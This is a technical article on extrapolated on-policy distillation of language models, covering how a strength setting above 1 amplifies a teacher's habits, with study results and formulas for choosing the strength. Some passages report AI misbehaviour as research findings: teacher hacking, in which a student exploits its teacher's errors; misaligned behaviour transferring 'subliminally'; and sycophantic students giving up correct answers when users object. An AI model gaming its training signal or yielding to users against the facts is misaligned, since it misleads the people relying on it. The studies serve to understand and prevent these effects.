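A policy can also outperform the tuned model because it started from a better model. Direct-OPD applies this idea by training a strong student on the log ratio of a small tuned model to its base. The small model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had 1.5 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning had raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 28.5% to 51.3%.

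| Student | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

Two of the students were already better than the small tuned model. Ordinary distillation from that model lowered the score of one of them, R1-Distill-7B, to about 50%. Training on the log ratio improved the student because the ratio leaves out the small model's general weakness and keeps what reinforcement learning changed.

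None of the three students exaggerated that change. On the 2024 problems, their log-odds of a correct answer rose 27% to 41% as much as the small model's had. A company with a small model tuned on the letters and a larger model that already writes well could use the same method. But the resulting model can still overdo a habit that the larger model already had, as the earlier example of thank-yous showed.

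Feng and colleagues found that a higher reward didn't always mean better performance. They normally trained on only the first 2,000 tokens of each response. Training Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 tokens moved it further in the small model's direction but gave a lower average score (45.6% versus 48.8%). They attribute this to the small models' log ratio becoming large and unreliable late in a long response, where the text no longer resembles anything those models would write. When they varied the KL penalty, the runs with the highest reward only sometimes had the best accuracy, so they adjust the penalty during training.

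*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a method that adds a weak pair's difference to a strong model. Adding too little has no useful effect, and adding too much can distort the strong model's predictions.

### Exploiting the teacher

The main objection to extrapolation is that a tuned model only approximates what the developer wants, and a student can exploit its errors. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) calls this teacher hacking, which happens when a student keeps getting closer to its teacher while getting further from what the teacher was meant to imitate.

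To measure this, Tiapkin and colleagues used a third model, the oracle, to supply the ideal answers. In the letters example, the correspondent would be the oracle. A teacher learned from a limited number of the oracle's answers, and a student then learned from the teacher. When the student trained on a fixed set of the teacher's answers for up to 50 passes, its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose again. This pattern appeared on new prompts, so it wasn't ordinary overfitting. The effect disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers throughout training, which they attributed to the greater diversity of the data.

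On-policy distillation always uses fresh answers, so this finding is encouraging for λ = 1, but less so for higher strengths. The students in these experiments were trained to match the teacher itself. At λ = 1.25, the target already magnifies the teacher's errors, and more diverse data would only help the student match that target.

Even at λ = 1, on-policy distillation can fail badly. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, trained three pairs of student and teacher on mathematics. At first, accuracy improved and almost no responses were repetitive. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly all responses reached the maximum length, 30% to 60% of them ended in long repetitions, and accuracy collapsed.

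Once a text has begun to repeat itself, language models assign a high probability to further repetition. The teacher does too, so the student gets a high reward for repeated tokens. Luo and colleagues found that after the collapse, repetitive tokens made up about 30% of the total and received on average four to nine times as much reward as other tokens. Each update then makes repetition more common, which gives it more weight in the next update. The usual token-by-token update does not penalize the earlier choice that led into the loop.

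*Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes a student model that wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times in answers to math problems. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions of a phrase cut the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63, so a developer who watched only the divergence would have thought training was going very well.

The lengthening may have more than one cause. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces some of it to teachers and students that use different special tokens to end a response. If the teacher gives the student's end token a low probability, distillation teaches the student not to stop. *SimpleOPD* (2026) also reports much longer and more repetitive responses from newer models, and its remedies include leaving special tokens out of the loss. Another remedy is a KL penalty toward the student's starting point. Luo and colleagues combined such a penalty with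 ordinary training on good reference solutions, which raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter student from 28.9% to 36.1%.

The exact optimum at λ = 1 is the tuned model, so these failures don't exaggerate anything the teacher does, but they could easily be mistaken for exaggeration. If the company's letters get longer at λ = 1.25, it should check whether they also get longer at λ = 1 before attributing the change to the higher strength.

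A developer could check for problems before training. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranks a student's initial responses by the reward the teacher would give them. With one teacher, the higher-ranked responses were more often correct, and none were badly repetitive. With another, the higher-ranked responses were less often correct, and some were long and repetitive. Such responses were rare at first, but the teacher scored them highly, and training made them common.

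### When the log ratio mixes correctness and manner

Even a teacher trained on checked answers differs from its student in style. Fang, Zhong and colleagues sorted the tokens of 8,192 mathematics solutions by type and measured the log ratio of a teacher to the student's starting point. The ratio's average size was 1.23 at stylistic tokens, such as "let's", answer labels and formatting marks, and 0.35 at mathematical tokens, such as numbers, operators and technical terms. Mathematical tokens were about eight times as common, so they still contributed roughly twice as much of the total signal. If the teacher were trained to write letters, the stylistic share would probably be much larger.

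Their own method starts with a student that has already been through a general round of fine-tuning. The reward is the log ratio of the current student to its pretrained base, applied only at tokens where the teacher favors a change in the same direction. With this check, students scored 7.8 to 10.4 points higher than with ordinary distillation, and the largest student reached 76.1%, above its teacher's 73.8%.

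When trained without the teacher's check, the final model answered every problem in 5 to 13 tokens and got none right. Because the current student is in the ratio's numerator, each update pushed it further from the base model, whether or not the change was useful.

A third version is closer to what the company would do. It kept the teacher's check but fixed the numerator at the student's starting point, so the reward was a log ratio of a tuned model to its base that did not change during training. This raised the student's average from 25.0% to 34.5%, so the log ratio was useful as a reward. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher reached 42.9%.

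The company has no stronger teacher to check the direction of each change, and correctness is only part of what it wants from a letter. More correct answers are always an improvement, but a stylistic habit can be used too often. Suppose the correspondent always gives the company's returns address and opens 60% of letters with "Thank you for your patience". The tuned model matches the 60% rate for the opening but gives the address only 90% of the time. With the base rates used earlier, 1% for the address and 2% for the opening, a strength of 1.25 improves the address rate to 98% but exaggerates the opening, raising it to 81%.

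## How much is a demonstrated habit amplified?

*ErrOPD*, which taught models to end a list one item early, measures the amplification most directly. The habit depends on a single token and its frequency is known, so the results directly test the formula for a habit that is either present or absent.

### The experiment

Li, Jiang and colleagues gave models eight items, such as products matching a shopping query, and asked them to list the items with a score for each. They fine-tuned some models, called teachers, on lists where one in five stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then stopped early in 19% to 22% of their own lists. A comparable habit in the letters would be leaving out the closing line in one letter out of five.

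The students were smaller models, first fine-tuned on the same task. The fine-tuned checkpoint was both the student's starting point and the denominator of the log ratio. A Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher on shopping queries. Students from the Llama, Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3 families scored fashion reviews.

Each run had 42 steps of on-policy distillation with 128 prompts per step, and most settings had three to five runs with different random seeds. The runs used strengths of λ = 1 and λ = 1.4. After training, each student wrote four lists for each of about 200 new prompts, sampling from its own probabilities, and the researchers counted the lists that stopped early.

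### Students that already had the habit

Most students almost never stopped early, so Li, Jiang and colleagues also prepared some that occasionally did, to study amplification. The last column shows the rate the two-way formula gives for λ = 1.4.

| Student | Start | Teacher | After training, λ = 1 | After training, λ = 1.4 | Formula, λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.3% | 19.4% | 21.1% | 49.4% | 43% |
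| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.8% | 19.4% | 20.3% | 38.9% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.0% | 22.0% | 19.9% | 40.9% | 45% |

At λ = 1, every student ended within about 2 points of its teacher. At λ = 1.4, the students stopped early about 2 to 2.5 times as often as their teachers. The amplification *A* on the log-odds scale, with the student's start as the base, was 1.5, 1.5 and 1.3 in the three rows, close to the 1.4 that the formula predicts.

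The equation for the speed of training, described earlier, also predicted the rises well here. The researchers fitted its one constant on a different run. For the student in the first row, it predicted rises of 18.9 points at λ = 1 and 42.5 points at λ = 1.4, and the actual rises were 19.8 and 48.1. For the second student, it predicted 16.9 and 32.9, and the actual rises were 16.5 and 35.1.

The student that started with the rarer habit ended with the more frequent one, as the formula predicts. Another student started out stopping early about as often as its teacher (18.6% versus 18.2%). Its rate late in training was 21.6% at λ = 1 and 22.0% at λ = 1.4, so the higher strength made almost no difference.

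A whole sentence could spread in the same way. In a test on database queries, the teacher followed 14.4% of its queries with "This query returns the requested information." Before ordinary distillation, a student added text to 2.6% of its queries. Afterward, it added text to 8.8%, nearly always using the teacher's exact sentence. This resembles a stock phrase in the letters, although the outcome again depended on one token, where the student either stopped or began a new line.

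### Habits the student almost never shows

In the speed equation, a habit that the student rarely shows gets only a weak push. Li, Jiang and colleagues call the cause the student-probability factor, which comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL, the usual choice, averages over tokens drawn from the student, while forward KL averages over tokens drawn from the teacher. Both are lowest when the student matches the teacher, but only reverse KL has the student-probability factor.

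The next table assumes a teacher that shows the habit 20% of the time. The push is the initial change in the student's log-odds each time the decision comes up, in arbitrary units.

| Student's rate | Push, reverse KL | Push, forward KL | Target at λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.008 | 0.40 | 72% |
| 1% | 0.064 | 0.38 | 47% |
| 3% | 0.12 | 0.34 | 37% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 26% |

The rarest habit has the most exaggerated target, but training pushes students toward it most weakly, so students without the habit hardly ever acquired it in 42 steps. The exception, a Qwen3.5-0.8B run at λ = 1.4, ended at 70.7%.

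To check that the size of the push was the cause, the researchers changed it only at the point where the list could end early. In a version of reverse KL that scores the whole vocabulary, tripling the push there raised the error rate from zero to 7.2% in 42 steps, and multiplying it by ten raised the rate to 17.0%. The size of the overall training step barely changed.

Ordinary distillation worked even when the student rarely showed the habit at the start. A Qwen3 student that initially stopped early in 0.05% of lists rose by only 1.0 point at λ = 1, but one that started at 0.11% rose by 11.7 points. For Qwen3.5-4B, the shift to a larger rise came at a starting rate between 0.09% and 0.33%. A phrase that appears in one in 500 of the company's letters might therefore be common enough to spread quickly, even though a reader of 100 letters would probably never see it.

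A student can also acquire a rare habit late in training. In the runs of 210 steps, the three Qwen3 students that acquired the error ended at 17% to 20%, about the teacher's rate, while the other five stayed near zero. With the same task and training recipe, students acquired and kept the error in two of eight Olmo 3 runs and one of 24 Llama runs. These runs used λ = 1. At λ = 1.4, the target rate for a student that acquired the habit would be much higher.

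The score for each token helps explain why extrapolation does little at first. It can be written as

$$\lambda\,\big[\log p_{\text{tuned}}-\log p_{\text{student}}\big]+(\lambda-1)\,\big[\log p_{\text{student}}-\log p_{\text{start}}\big].$$

At the first step, the student is identical to its starting model, so the second bracket is zero. A higher λ only makes the gradient larger at that point, and the Adam optimizer cancels this by rescaling its steps. Later, the second bracket rewards whatever the student has already moved toward. Extrapolation therefore doesn't amplify a habit until the student has started to learn it.

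### When another decision carries the habit

A student can pick up a teacher's rare habit through learning a related one. Li, Jiang and colleagues prepared a student that often kept listing items after the eighth but never stopped after the seventh. Distillation from a teacher that occasionally stopped early removed the extra items, but it also made the student stop too early in 9.0% of lists at λ = 1 and 94.6% at λ = 1.4. With a teacher that never stopped early, distillation removed the extra items just as completely, and the student stopped early in at most 0.2% of lists.

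The decisions to stop after the seventh and eighth items share parameters, so changing one also changed the other. Something similar could happen to the company's student if it writes longer letters than the correspondent. As it learns to finish sooner, the student might also learn to leave out the closing line, and a λ above 1 would then amplify that omission.

An accidental mismatch in the prompt format provided another example. With the mismatched format, a Qwen3 teacher omitted the list's opening bracket in 22.4% of its outputs, and the student did so in 4.6%. The table shows how often the bracket was missing in the last 14 steps of training.

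| λ | Runs | Formula | Median run | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22% | 15% | 6%, 18% |
| 1.25 | 10 | 31% | 18% | 11%, 97% |
| 1.4 | 10 | 37% | 51% | 10%, 99% |
| 2 | 3 | 63% | 99.7% | 99.7%, 99.8% |

The runs at each strength differed only in random seed. At λ = 1.25, Yang and colleagues' default, seven runs stayed below 28% and three went above 70%. The second bracket of the score may explain this split, since it reinforces early movement that could be partly due to chance. A developer who trained only once at 1.25 would probably have seen nothing wrong. When the researchers corrected the prompt format, no run failed this way, even at λ = 2.

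### Phrases and length in mathematics

Natural habits spread more easily than the planted error. Li, Jiang and colleagues also distilled a mathematics teacher, tuned by reinforcement learning, into Qwen3-1.7B. They used Yang and colleagues' settings, which had a learning rate ten times higher and batches eight times larger than in the list experiments. These runs trained the student about 57 times as much as the list experiments did, counting the learning rate and the number of prompts together.

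The researchers identified 4,787 words and short phrases that distinguished the teacher's solutions from the student's. For each one, they measured the share of the frequency gap that the student had closed (*A*) after 30 steps at λ = 1. How rare a phrase was at the start made almost no difference to this share (rank correlation 0.07). For the 1,248 phrases that never appeared in the student's 1,024 initial samples, the median share was 97%.

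This contradicts the student-probability factor less than it seems to. Most of the new phrases were made of words the student already used, and a phrase missing from 1,024 samples can still be far more likely in the right context than the planted error was. Longer answers also give phrases more chances to appear.

The solutions did become much longer, rising from an average of 1,464 tokens to about 8,900, compared with 6,619 for the teacher. The amplification *A* for length was therefore about 1.4, although with λ = 1 the exact optimum would have the teacher's length. On a separate set of easier problems, lengths rose from about 900 tokens to 4,500, compared with the teacher's 3,400, so *A* was again about 1.4. The same training reproduced the typical phrase almost exactly but overshot on length. The researchers suggest that known length biases of distillation may explain this overshoot,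 since nothing in the loss rewards finishing an answer.

### How the length limit changes the result

Whether λ = 2 looked harmful or helpful in mathematics depended on how long the students' answers could be. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested the same students on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, once with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and once with a limit of about 32,000. An answer that reached the limit counted as wrong.

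| λ | Cut off, 16K limit | Accuracy, 16K limit | Cut off, 32K limit | Accuracy, 32K limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3% | 37.3% | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| 1.25 | 53.1% | 36.7% | 0.4% | 43.6% |
| 1.5 | 62.8% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 32.1% | 3.9% | 45.4% |

Between λ = 1 and λ = 2, accuracy fell by 5 points with the shorter limit but rose by 6 with the longer one. Almost none of the cut-off answers were repetition loops, and most finished normally when allowed to run longer. The row for λ = 1.5 comes from a single run, so the leveling-off above that strength is uncertain.

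The tests that found lower scores at λ = 1.5 used the shorter limit, so truncation may explain part of the decline. But the extra length still costs money for anyone paying for tokens, and a student that needs 20,000 tokens for a problem its teacher solves in 10,000 has exaggerated something, even if its answer is right. In the company's case, whether a long-winded policy looks broken or merely thorough could depend on how strict the limit on letter length is.

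### Why greedy decoding hides a habit

Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so a habit with a probability of 20% never appears when the alternative has 80%. At λ = 1, the Qwen3 students in the first table stopped early in about a fifth of their sampled lists, but 98.8% and 100% of their greedy lists were valid.

At λ = 1.4, the share of valid greedy lists dropped to 43.5% for the student whose sampled error rate was near 50%, and to 83.2% for the other student. Greedy decoding can thus go from not showing a habit to showing it most of the time as the habit's probability passes one half. The habit sometimes shows below that point too. In the Llama and Olmo 3 families, students that had learned the error through forward KL produced somewhat fewer valid greedy lists.

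Discarding broken outputs before scoring creates a similar problem. One study examined 13 groups of checkpoints that each contained both a healthy and a failing one. Choosing the checkpoint whose readable outputs had the best ranking quality picked a failing one in 62% of groups, compared with 30% for a random choice. Scoring unreadable outputs as zero avoided the failing checkpoints in all 13 groups. The company should therefore sample its letters at the temperature it will use with customers and score every letter, including the unreadable ones.

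### From a list error to a writing style

These measurements are cleaner than any available for style, partly because the planted error depended on one choice per list, while a warm letter involves many small choices that influence one another. In the examples of auditing by amplified sampling, a whole reply could change much more than the formula for a single choice suggests.

The formula's target also depends on the denominator, which here was the student's own rate of stopping early. Suppose a developer instead used the tuned model's own base, and that base stopped early in only 0.01% of lists. For a teacher at 19.4%, the target at λ = 1.4 would be 84%, not the 43% in the first row of the table. A student that started at 1.3% would already sample the error often enough to move toward that target.

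Li, Jiang and colleagues didn't test tone or personality. Other experiments from 2026 did, but those that used on-policy distillation matched a teacher without extrapolating past it.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, instructed a teacher to answer science questions only in Spanish and distilled it into an English-speaking student. The student adopted Spanish in most setups, but not in on-policy distillation with reverse KL. The student-probability factor predicts this exception, because the student almost never began an answer in Spanish. The teacher could also continue the student's English text in English, so it may have pushed the student only weakly toward Spanish.

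*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that on-policy distillation with reverse KL can pass on a teacher's misaligned behavior "subliminally", through training data that doesn't show the behavior. A student may therefore acquire a habit that is absent from its training text.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested a character trait, caution, in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. The teacher was a copy of the student with a written description of a cautious character in its prompt. The description asked for a specific degree of caution and included the words "risk-averse, not timid". For example, the model should prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100, but should take a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5.

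After reverse-KL distillation at λ = 1, the best Qwen students chose the correct cautious option more often than their own prompted teachers in four changed versions of the test. Caution was always correct in those versions, so the students may just have become more cautious overall. In another version, the bets were close to the point where the described character would be indifferent, and the correct answer was to take the favorable bet. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma student was too cautious on every item. This looks like a caricature of the description, although it doesn't measure overshoot relative to the prompted teacher. The Gemma students also changed little over the first few million tokens and then quickly became more cautious, much as the list error appeared late in training.

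### Contrasting two models' answers

Preference training gives evidence about traits that come from a contrast between models. If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the preferences is the log of the ratio of the first model's probabilities to the second's. DPO then multiplies the student's starting probabilities by the ratio itself, raised to the power 1/β.

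Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used this setup to study how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. The larger model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller. After DPO on their answers, the rate at which the student gave in rose from 12% to 35%. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

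Across 15 students trained on different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates of the habit explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of that increase came from the contrast with the rejected answers. This comparison doesn't establish whether the students showed the habit more often than the model that wrote the preferred answers.

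The data contained no clear examples of the habit. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the assistant didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible, but this had little effect. Similarly, the company might read every letter, find nothing objectionable, and still train a model that agrees too readily with customers.

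Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) report the clearest growth in tone in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models traits such as a mystical, emotional tone ("bliss") or superstitious optimism ("lucky"), then repeatedly trained the models on their own output. A language model scored each trait from 1 to 100. With ordinary fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In one set of 270 trials on synthetic documents, only 12 showed a lasting increase of at least 15 points.

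DPO gave a different result. In each round, the latest model wrote the preferred answers, the original model wrote the rejected ones, and training continued from the latest model. The target for a round was

$$p_{\text{new}}\propto p_{\text{latest}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{latest}}}{p_{\text{original}}}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which is extrapolation with λ = 1 + 1/β. With the values of β they tried, λ ranged from 3.5 to 41 in every round, though each round was too short to get near its target. The bliss and lucky scores rose over most series of rounds, sometimes to an extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment hardly at all.

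The bliss model's replies stayed mostly readable but broke into short, repetitive sentences, such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." In the runs where the trait happened to grow, next-word choices at first became more varied, so the growth wasn't just a loss of variety. Variety later fell sharply in the runs that became incoherent.

When Roe and colleagues restarted each round from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The formula still gives a λ of 1/β, between 2.5 and 40, so the targets were still extreme, but each round was short and changes no longer accumulated from one round to the next. The scores compare each model with the first one trained on the trait, not with the demonstrations. Because the demonstrations were already effusive, some of the increase may have brought the models closer to them.

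## How should the strength be set?

A developer can choose the strength by working backward from a limit on how common each habit may become. For a habit that is either present or absent, the earlier formula gives its rate at each strength. Solving that formula for λ gives the strength that produces a chosen rate:

$$\lambda=\frac{\operatorname{logit}(\text{target})-\operatorname{logit}(\text{base})}{\operatorname{logit}(\text{tuned})-\operatorname{logit}(\text{base})}.$$

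Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of the base model's letters and 20% of the tuned model's, and the company will accept it in up to 25%. The three logits are −4.60, −1.39 and −1.10, so λ can be at most 3.50/3.21, or about 1.09. At λ = 1.25, a common default, the phrase would appear in 36% of letters.

### Each feature has its own ceiling

The limits should come from letters that the company kept out of the fine-tuning, because those show what the correspondent actually does. The next table applies the formula to four features from earlier examples. The limit for hedges is the correspondent's own rate, and the other limits are invented.

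| Feature | Base | Tuned | Requirement | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Thank you for your patience" | 2% | 60% | at most 65% | at most 1.05 |
| Mentions the postal strike | 0.1% | 2% | at most 3% | at most 1.14 |
| Hedges, as a share of sentences | 10% | 30% | at most 35% | at most 1.17 |
| Gives the company's own returns address | 1% | 90% | at least 98% | at least 1.25 |

No strength meets all four requirements. At λ = 1.05, the opening stays within its limit, but the address rises only from 90% to 93%. The address needs λ = 1.25, which would push the opening to 81%, so any single λ is a compromise between features the company wants more of and features that are already common enough. Some features need a λ below 1. Cutting mentions of the strike from 2% to 0.5% would take λ = 0.54, which would also undo much of the useful fine-tuning.

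The ceiling on λ is lowest for habits that the base model almost never shows. In the first example, the ceiling is 1.09. It would be 1.35 if the base model used the phrase in 10% of its letters, and 1.05 if it used the phrase in 0.1%. Habits that are rare in the base model also distinguish the demonstrations most, so a strength that is safe for most features can still make the most recognizable ones too common.

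The company would need a fairly large sample to use the formula. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 20% and 25%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,100 letters from each model. Low base rates are harder to measure, but errors in them matter less. Mistaking a base rate of 0.1% for 1% moves the ceiling only from 1.05 to 1.09.

The formula describes the target, but training can overshoot it, as it did with two students in Li, Jiang and colleagues' list experiments. The company should therefore start well below the ceilings it calculates.

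### The best fixed strength varies

Many experiments use λ = 1.25 because earlier ones did. Yang and colleagues chose it after trying strengths up to 1.5 with one student model, then used it in all their later experiments without further tuning. Fang, Zhong and colleagues used the same value for every extrapolated run.

*REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared several strengths using the same base model and nearly the same training problems as Yang and colleagues. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) tried three strengths on a different pair of models, and Li, Chen and colleagues tried six on another pair. The table shows the strength that gave the highest accuracy in each case.

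| Experiment | Best λ | Accuracy at best λ | Accuracy at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, mathematics, one teacher | 1.25 | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| Sun and colleagues, programming, one teacher | 1.5 | 63.6% | 62.6% |
| Sun and colleagues, mathematics, two teachers | 1.25 and 1.75 | 47.0% | 46.4% |
| Sun and colleagues, programming, two teachers | 1.25 | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Fang, Wang and Pei, mathematics | 1.25 | 32.1% | 26.1% |
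| Li, Chen and colleagues, mathematics | 0.75 and 1 | 52.9% | 52.9% |

Accuracy can fall and then rise as λ increases. In programming with one teacher, it was 62.6% at λ = 1, 61.7% at 1.25 and 63.6% at 1.5. A developer who tried only 1 and 1.25 would have concluded that extrapolation hurts accuracy, but Yang and colleagues had found 1.25 better than 1 in almost the same setting.

Some of this variation is noise. Random sampling of answers gives Sun and colleagues' scores standard errors of up to 0.8 points in mathematics and 0.9 in programming, about as large as most of the gains in the table. Fang, Wang and Pei's run at λ = 1 scored 26.1%, while a separate run of ordinary distillation, which has the same target, scored 27.6%. Noise of that size can't explain their gain at λ = 1.25 or the drop to 23.3% at λ = 2.

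The auditing experiments showed that the effect of a given λ also depends on how far fine-tuning moved the model. Feng and colleagues note that for a model tuned by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the log ratio equals the reward divided by the penalty's coefficient, minus a constant. A developer who has only the two models can't recover the scale of either the reward or the penalty. Feng and colleagues therefore doubt that any fixed coefficient will carry over between settings. Their method, Direct-OPD, adjusts the penalty during training according to whether the average reward is positive or negative. When Fang, Wang and Pei tested Direct-OPD, it reached 34.1% accuracy with the adjustable penalty, and 32.2% and 31.1% with two fixed penalties.

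Noise in the training signal is a reason to keep λ close to 1. Li, Chen and colleagues found that the signal's variance was lowest at about λ = 1.14, where its two parts partly offset each other. Above about 1.3, most of the variance came from the extrapolated part.

All of these experiments chose λ by accuracy, so they don't tell the company at what strength a habit becomes excessive.

### Varying the strength by token

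Image generators keep the benefit of guidance when they apply it only at middle noise levels, so a constant strength may not be the best choice for text either. REOPD gives each token its own strength. The score for a token is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}}{p_{\text{student}}}+\gamma\,q\,\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}}{p_{\text{reference}}},$$

which amounts to a strength of 1 + γ*q*. The token weight *q* is between 0 and 1, and all tokens in a batch share the budget γ, which is also between 0 and 1. The first term, ordinary distillation, stays the same for every token.

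The token weight depends on how closely the student already agrees with the tuned model about the token. If *x* is the first term of the score, then

$$q=\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^{x}-x-1}{0.007}\right).$$

When the tuned model and the student give the token the same probability, *q* is 1. If the tuned model's probability is 10% higher, *q* falls to about 0.5, and if it is 20% higher, to 0.08. Extrapolation therefore acts almost entirely on tokens where the student has already caught up with the tuned model.

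The batch budget rises with the share of the total log ratio that remains after token weighting. It falls as the remaining log ratios get larger, so that a batch with very large ratios doesn't dominate training. The budget was at or close to its cap of 1 for much of training. By the last ten steps, the average strength was between 1.82 and 1.85 in all three kinds of run.

REOPD performed about as well as the best fixed strength. With one teacher, its accuracy was 0.19 points higher than with the best λ for mathematics and 0.15 points lower than with the best λ for programming. With two teachers, it was 0.03 points higher in mathematics and 0.42 points higher in programming. These differences are smaller than the sampling error, so the main benefit is that a developer doesn't have to try several strengths. The method still has parameters to set, including the 0.007 in the weight formula, and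 the mathematics run used a short warm-up that the others didn't.

The token weights account for most of this performance. Removing them lowered math accuracy from 47.66% to 43.39%, while removing only the cap on the budget lowered it to 47.16%. With the token weights in place, a fixed budget of 0.25 scored the same as the adaptive one.

Sun and colleagues designed the weights to stabilize training, but the formula implies that they would also limit how much habits are exaggerated. Once the policy shows a habit more often than the tuned model does, the two models assign it different probabilities, so *q* falls and the extrapolation weakens. For a two-way choice, we can use the score to calculate the habit's rate when the pushes in the two directions balance. The last column assumes a budget of 1.

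| Feature | Base | Tuned | Fixed λ = 2 | Token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase from the first example | 1% | 20% | 86% | 25% |
| "Thank you for your patience" | 2% | 60% | 99% | 71% |
| Company's own returns address | 1% | 90% | over 99.9% | 99% |

The address would improve almost as much as with a fixed strength of 2, while the phrase and the opening would grow far less. The weight depends on the relative change in a token's probability, and going from 90% to 99% is a relative increase of only 10%. REOPD may therefore suit the letters better than its small gains in accuracy suggest. However, this calculation covers only single choices, and Sun and colleagues didn't count habits. The weights also can't distinguish good agreement from bad, so if the student and the tuned model agree on a mistake, REOPD extrapolates it at full strength.

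### Limiting the distance from the tuned model

With a fixed λ, the distance between the target and the tuned model varies from token to token, depending on how much the tuned model and its reference disagree. Fang, Wang and Pei's method, D²-OPD, chooses direction and distance separately and sets a limit on the distance itself.

At each position in the student's text, the software takes the tuned model's 16 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. It then builds a target of the form

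$$p_{\text{target}}(v)\propto p_{\text{tuned}}(v)\,e^{\beta d(v)},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{target}}\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned}})\le\varepsilon.$$

The score *d* sets the direction, and β sets how far to go. The software first tries β = 19. If the resulting target is more than ε (1 by default) from the tuned model, the software lowers β until the distance equals ε.

The direction combines two log ratios, which compare the tuned model with its own base and with the student's starting point. The ratio with the smaller variance under the tuned model gets more weight, and its reference counts as the nearer one. Suppose thanks appear in 50% of the base model's letters, 30% of the tuned model's and 10% of the student's. Moving away from the base would make thanks rarer than 30%, and moving away from the student would make them more common. The base is nearer by this measure, so the combined direction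 makes thanks rarer.

Finally, training uses forward KL, so the student can learn tokens that it almost never writes on its own.

The distance limit bounds how much probability the target can give to rare tokens. If a set of tokens has a combined probability ρ under the tuned model, Fang, Wang and Pei prove that its share of the target is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon+\log 2}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

With ε = 1, tokens that the tuned model writes one time in a million can have at most 12% of the target. A fixed λ has no such limit, and in the earlier example with stray code it gave one such token 88%. Restricting the target to 16 tokens would also exclude most stray code, much as the plausibility cutoff does during sampling.

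The limit constrains ordinary habits much less. The next table shows the highest rate that one option in a two-way choice could reach in the target, at the default ε and at an ε small enough to keep a 20% habit from exceeding 25%.

| Rate in the tuned model | Highest rate, ε = 1 | Highest rate, ε = 0.007 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 66% |
| 20% | 86% | 25% |
| 1% | 36% | 2.4% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 0.1% |

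In the example with three rates for thanks, the default settings would lower the rate from 30% to 0.6% without reaching the distance limit. To prevent caricature, the company would need an ε more than 100 times smaller than the default. An ε that small would have an advantage over a ceiling on λ, because the highest rate it allows doesn't depend on how often the base model shows the habit. But it would also limit the returns address to about 93%.

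Fang, Wang and Pei tested the method on three pairs of models and averaged accuracy over three mathematics competitions. For the third pair, the tuned model's own base was unavailable, so both log ratios used the student's starting point instead. That experiment used ε = 4.

| Tuned model and student | Student at start | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 | Best other method | D²-OPD | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
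| Qwen3-8B, 4B student | 19.6% | 27.6% | 32.1% | 37.7% | 47.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, 1.7B student | 4.8% | 14.2% | 20.0% | 20.8% | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, 8B student | 27.4% | 38.9% | 33.8% | 44.5% | 46.3% | 78.4% |

D²-OPD had the highest average each time, leading by 9.5 points with the first pair and by less than two with the others. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller leads could be chance. All the students remained far below their tuned models, so these gains don't show how the method behaves once a student catches up.

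To find out which parts mattered, Fang, Wang and Pei removed or replaced them one at a time with the first pair.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 47.19% |
| No hard distance limit | 43.30% |
| No soft penalty on distance | 45.59% |
| Neither limit nor penalty | 42.73% |
| Student's starting point as the only reference | 45.12% |
| Tuned model's base as the only reference | 44.27% |
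| Reverse KL | 44.36% |
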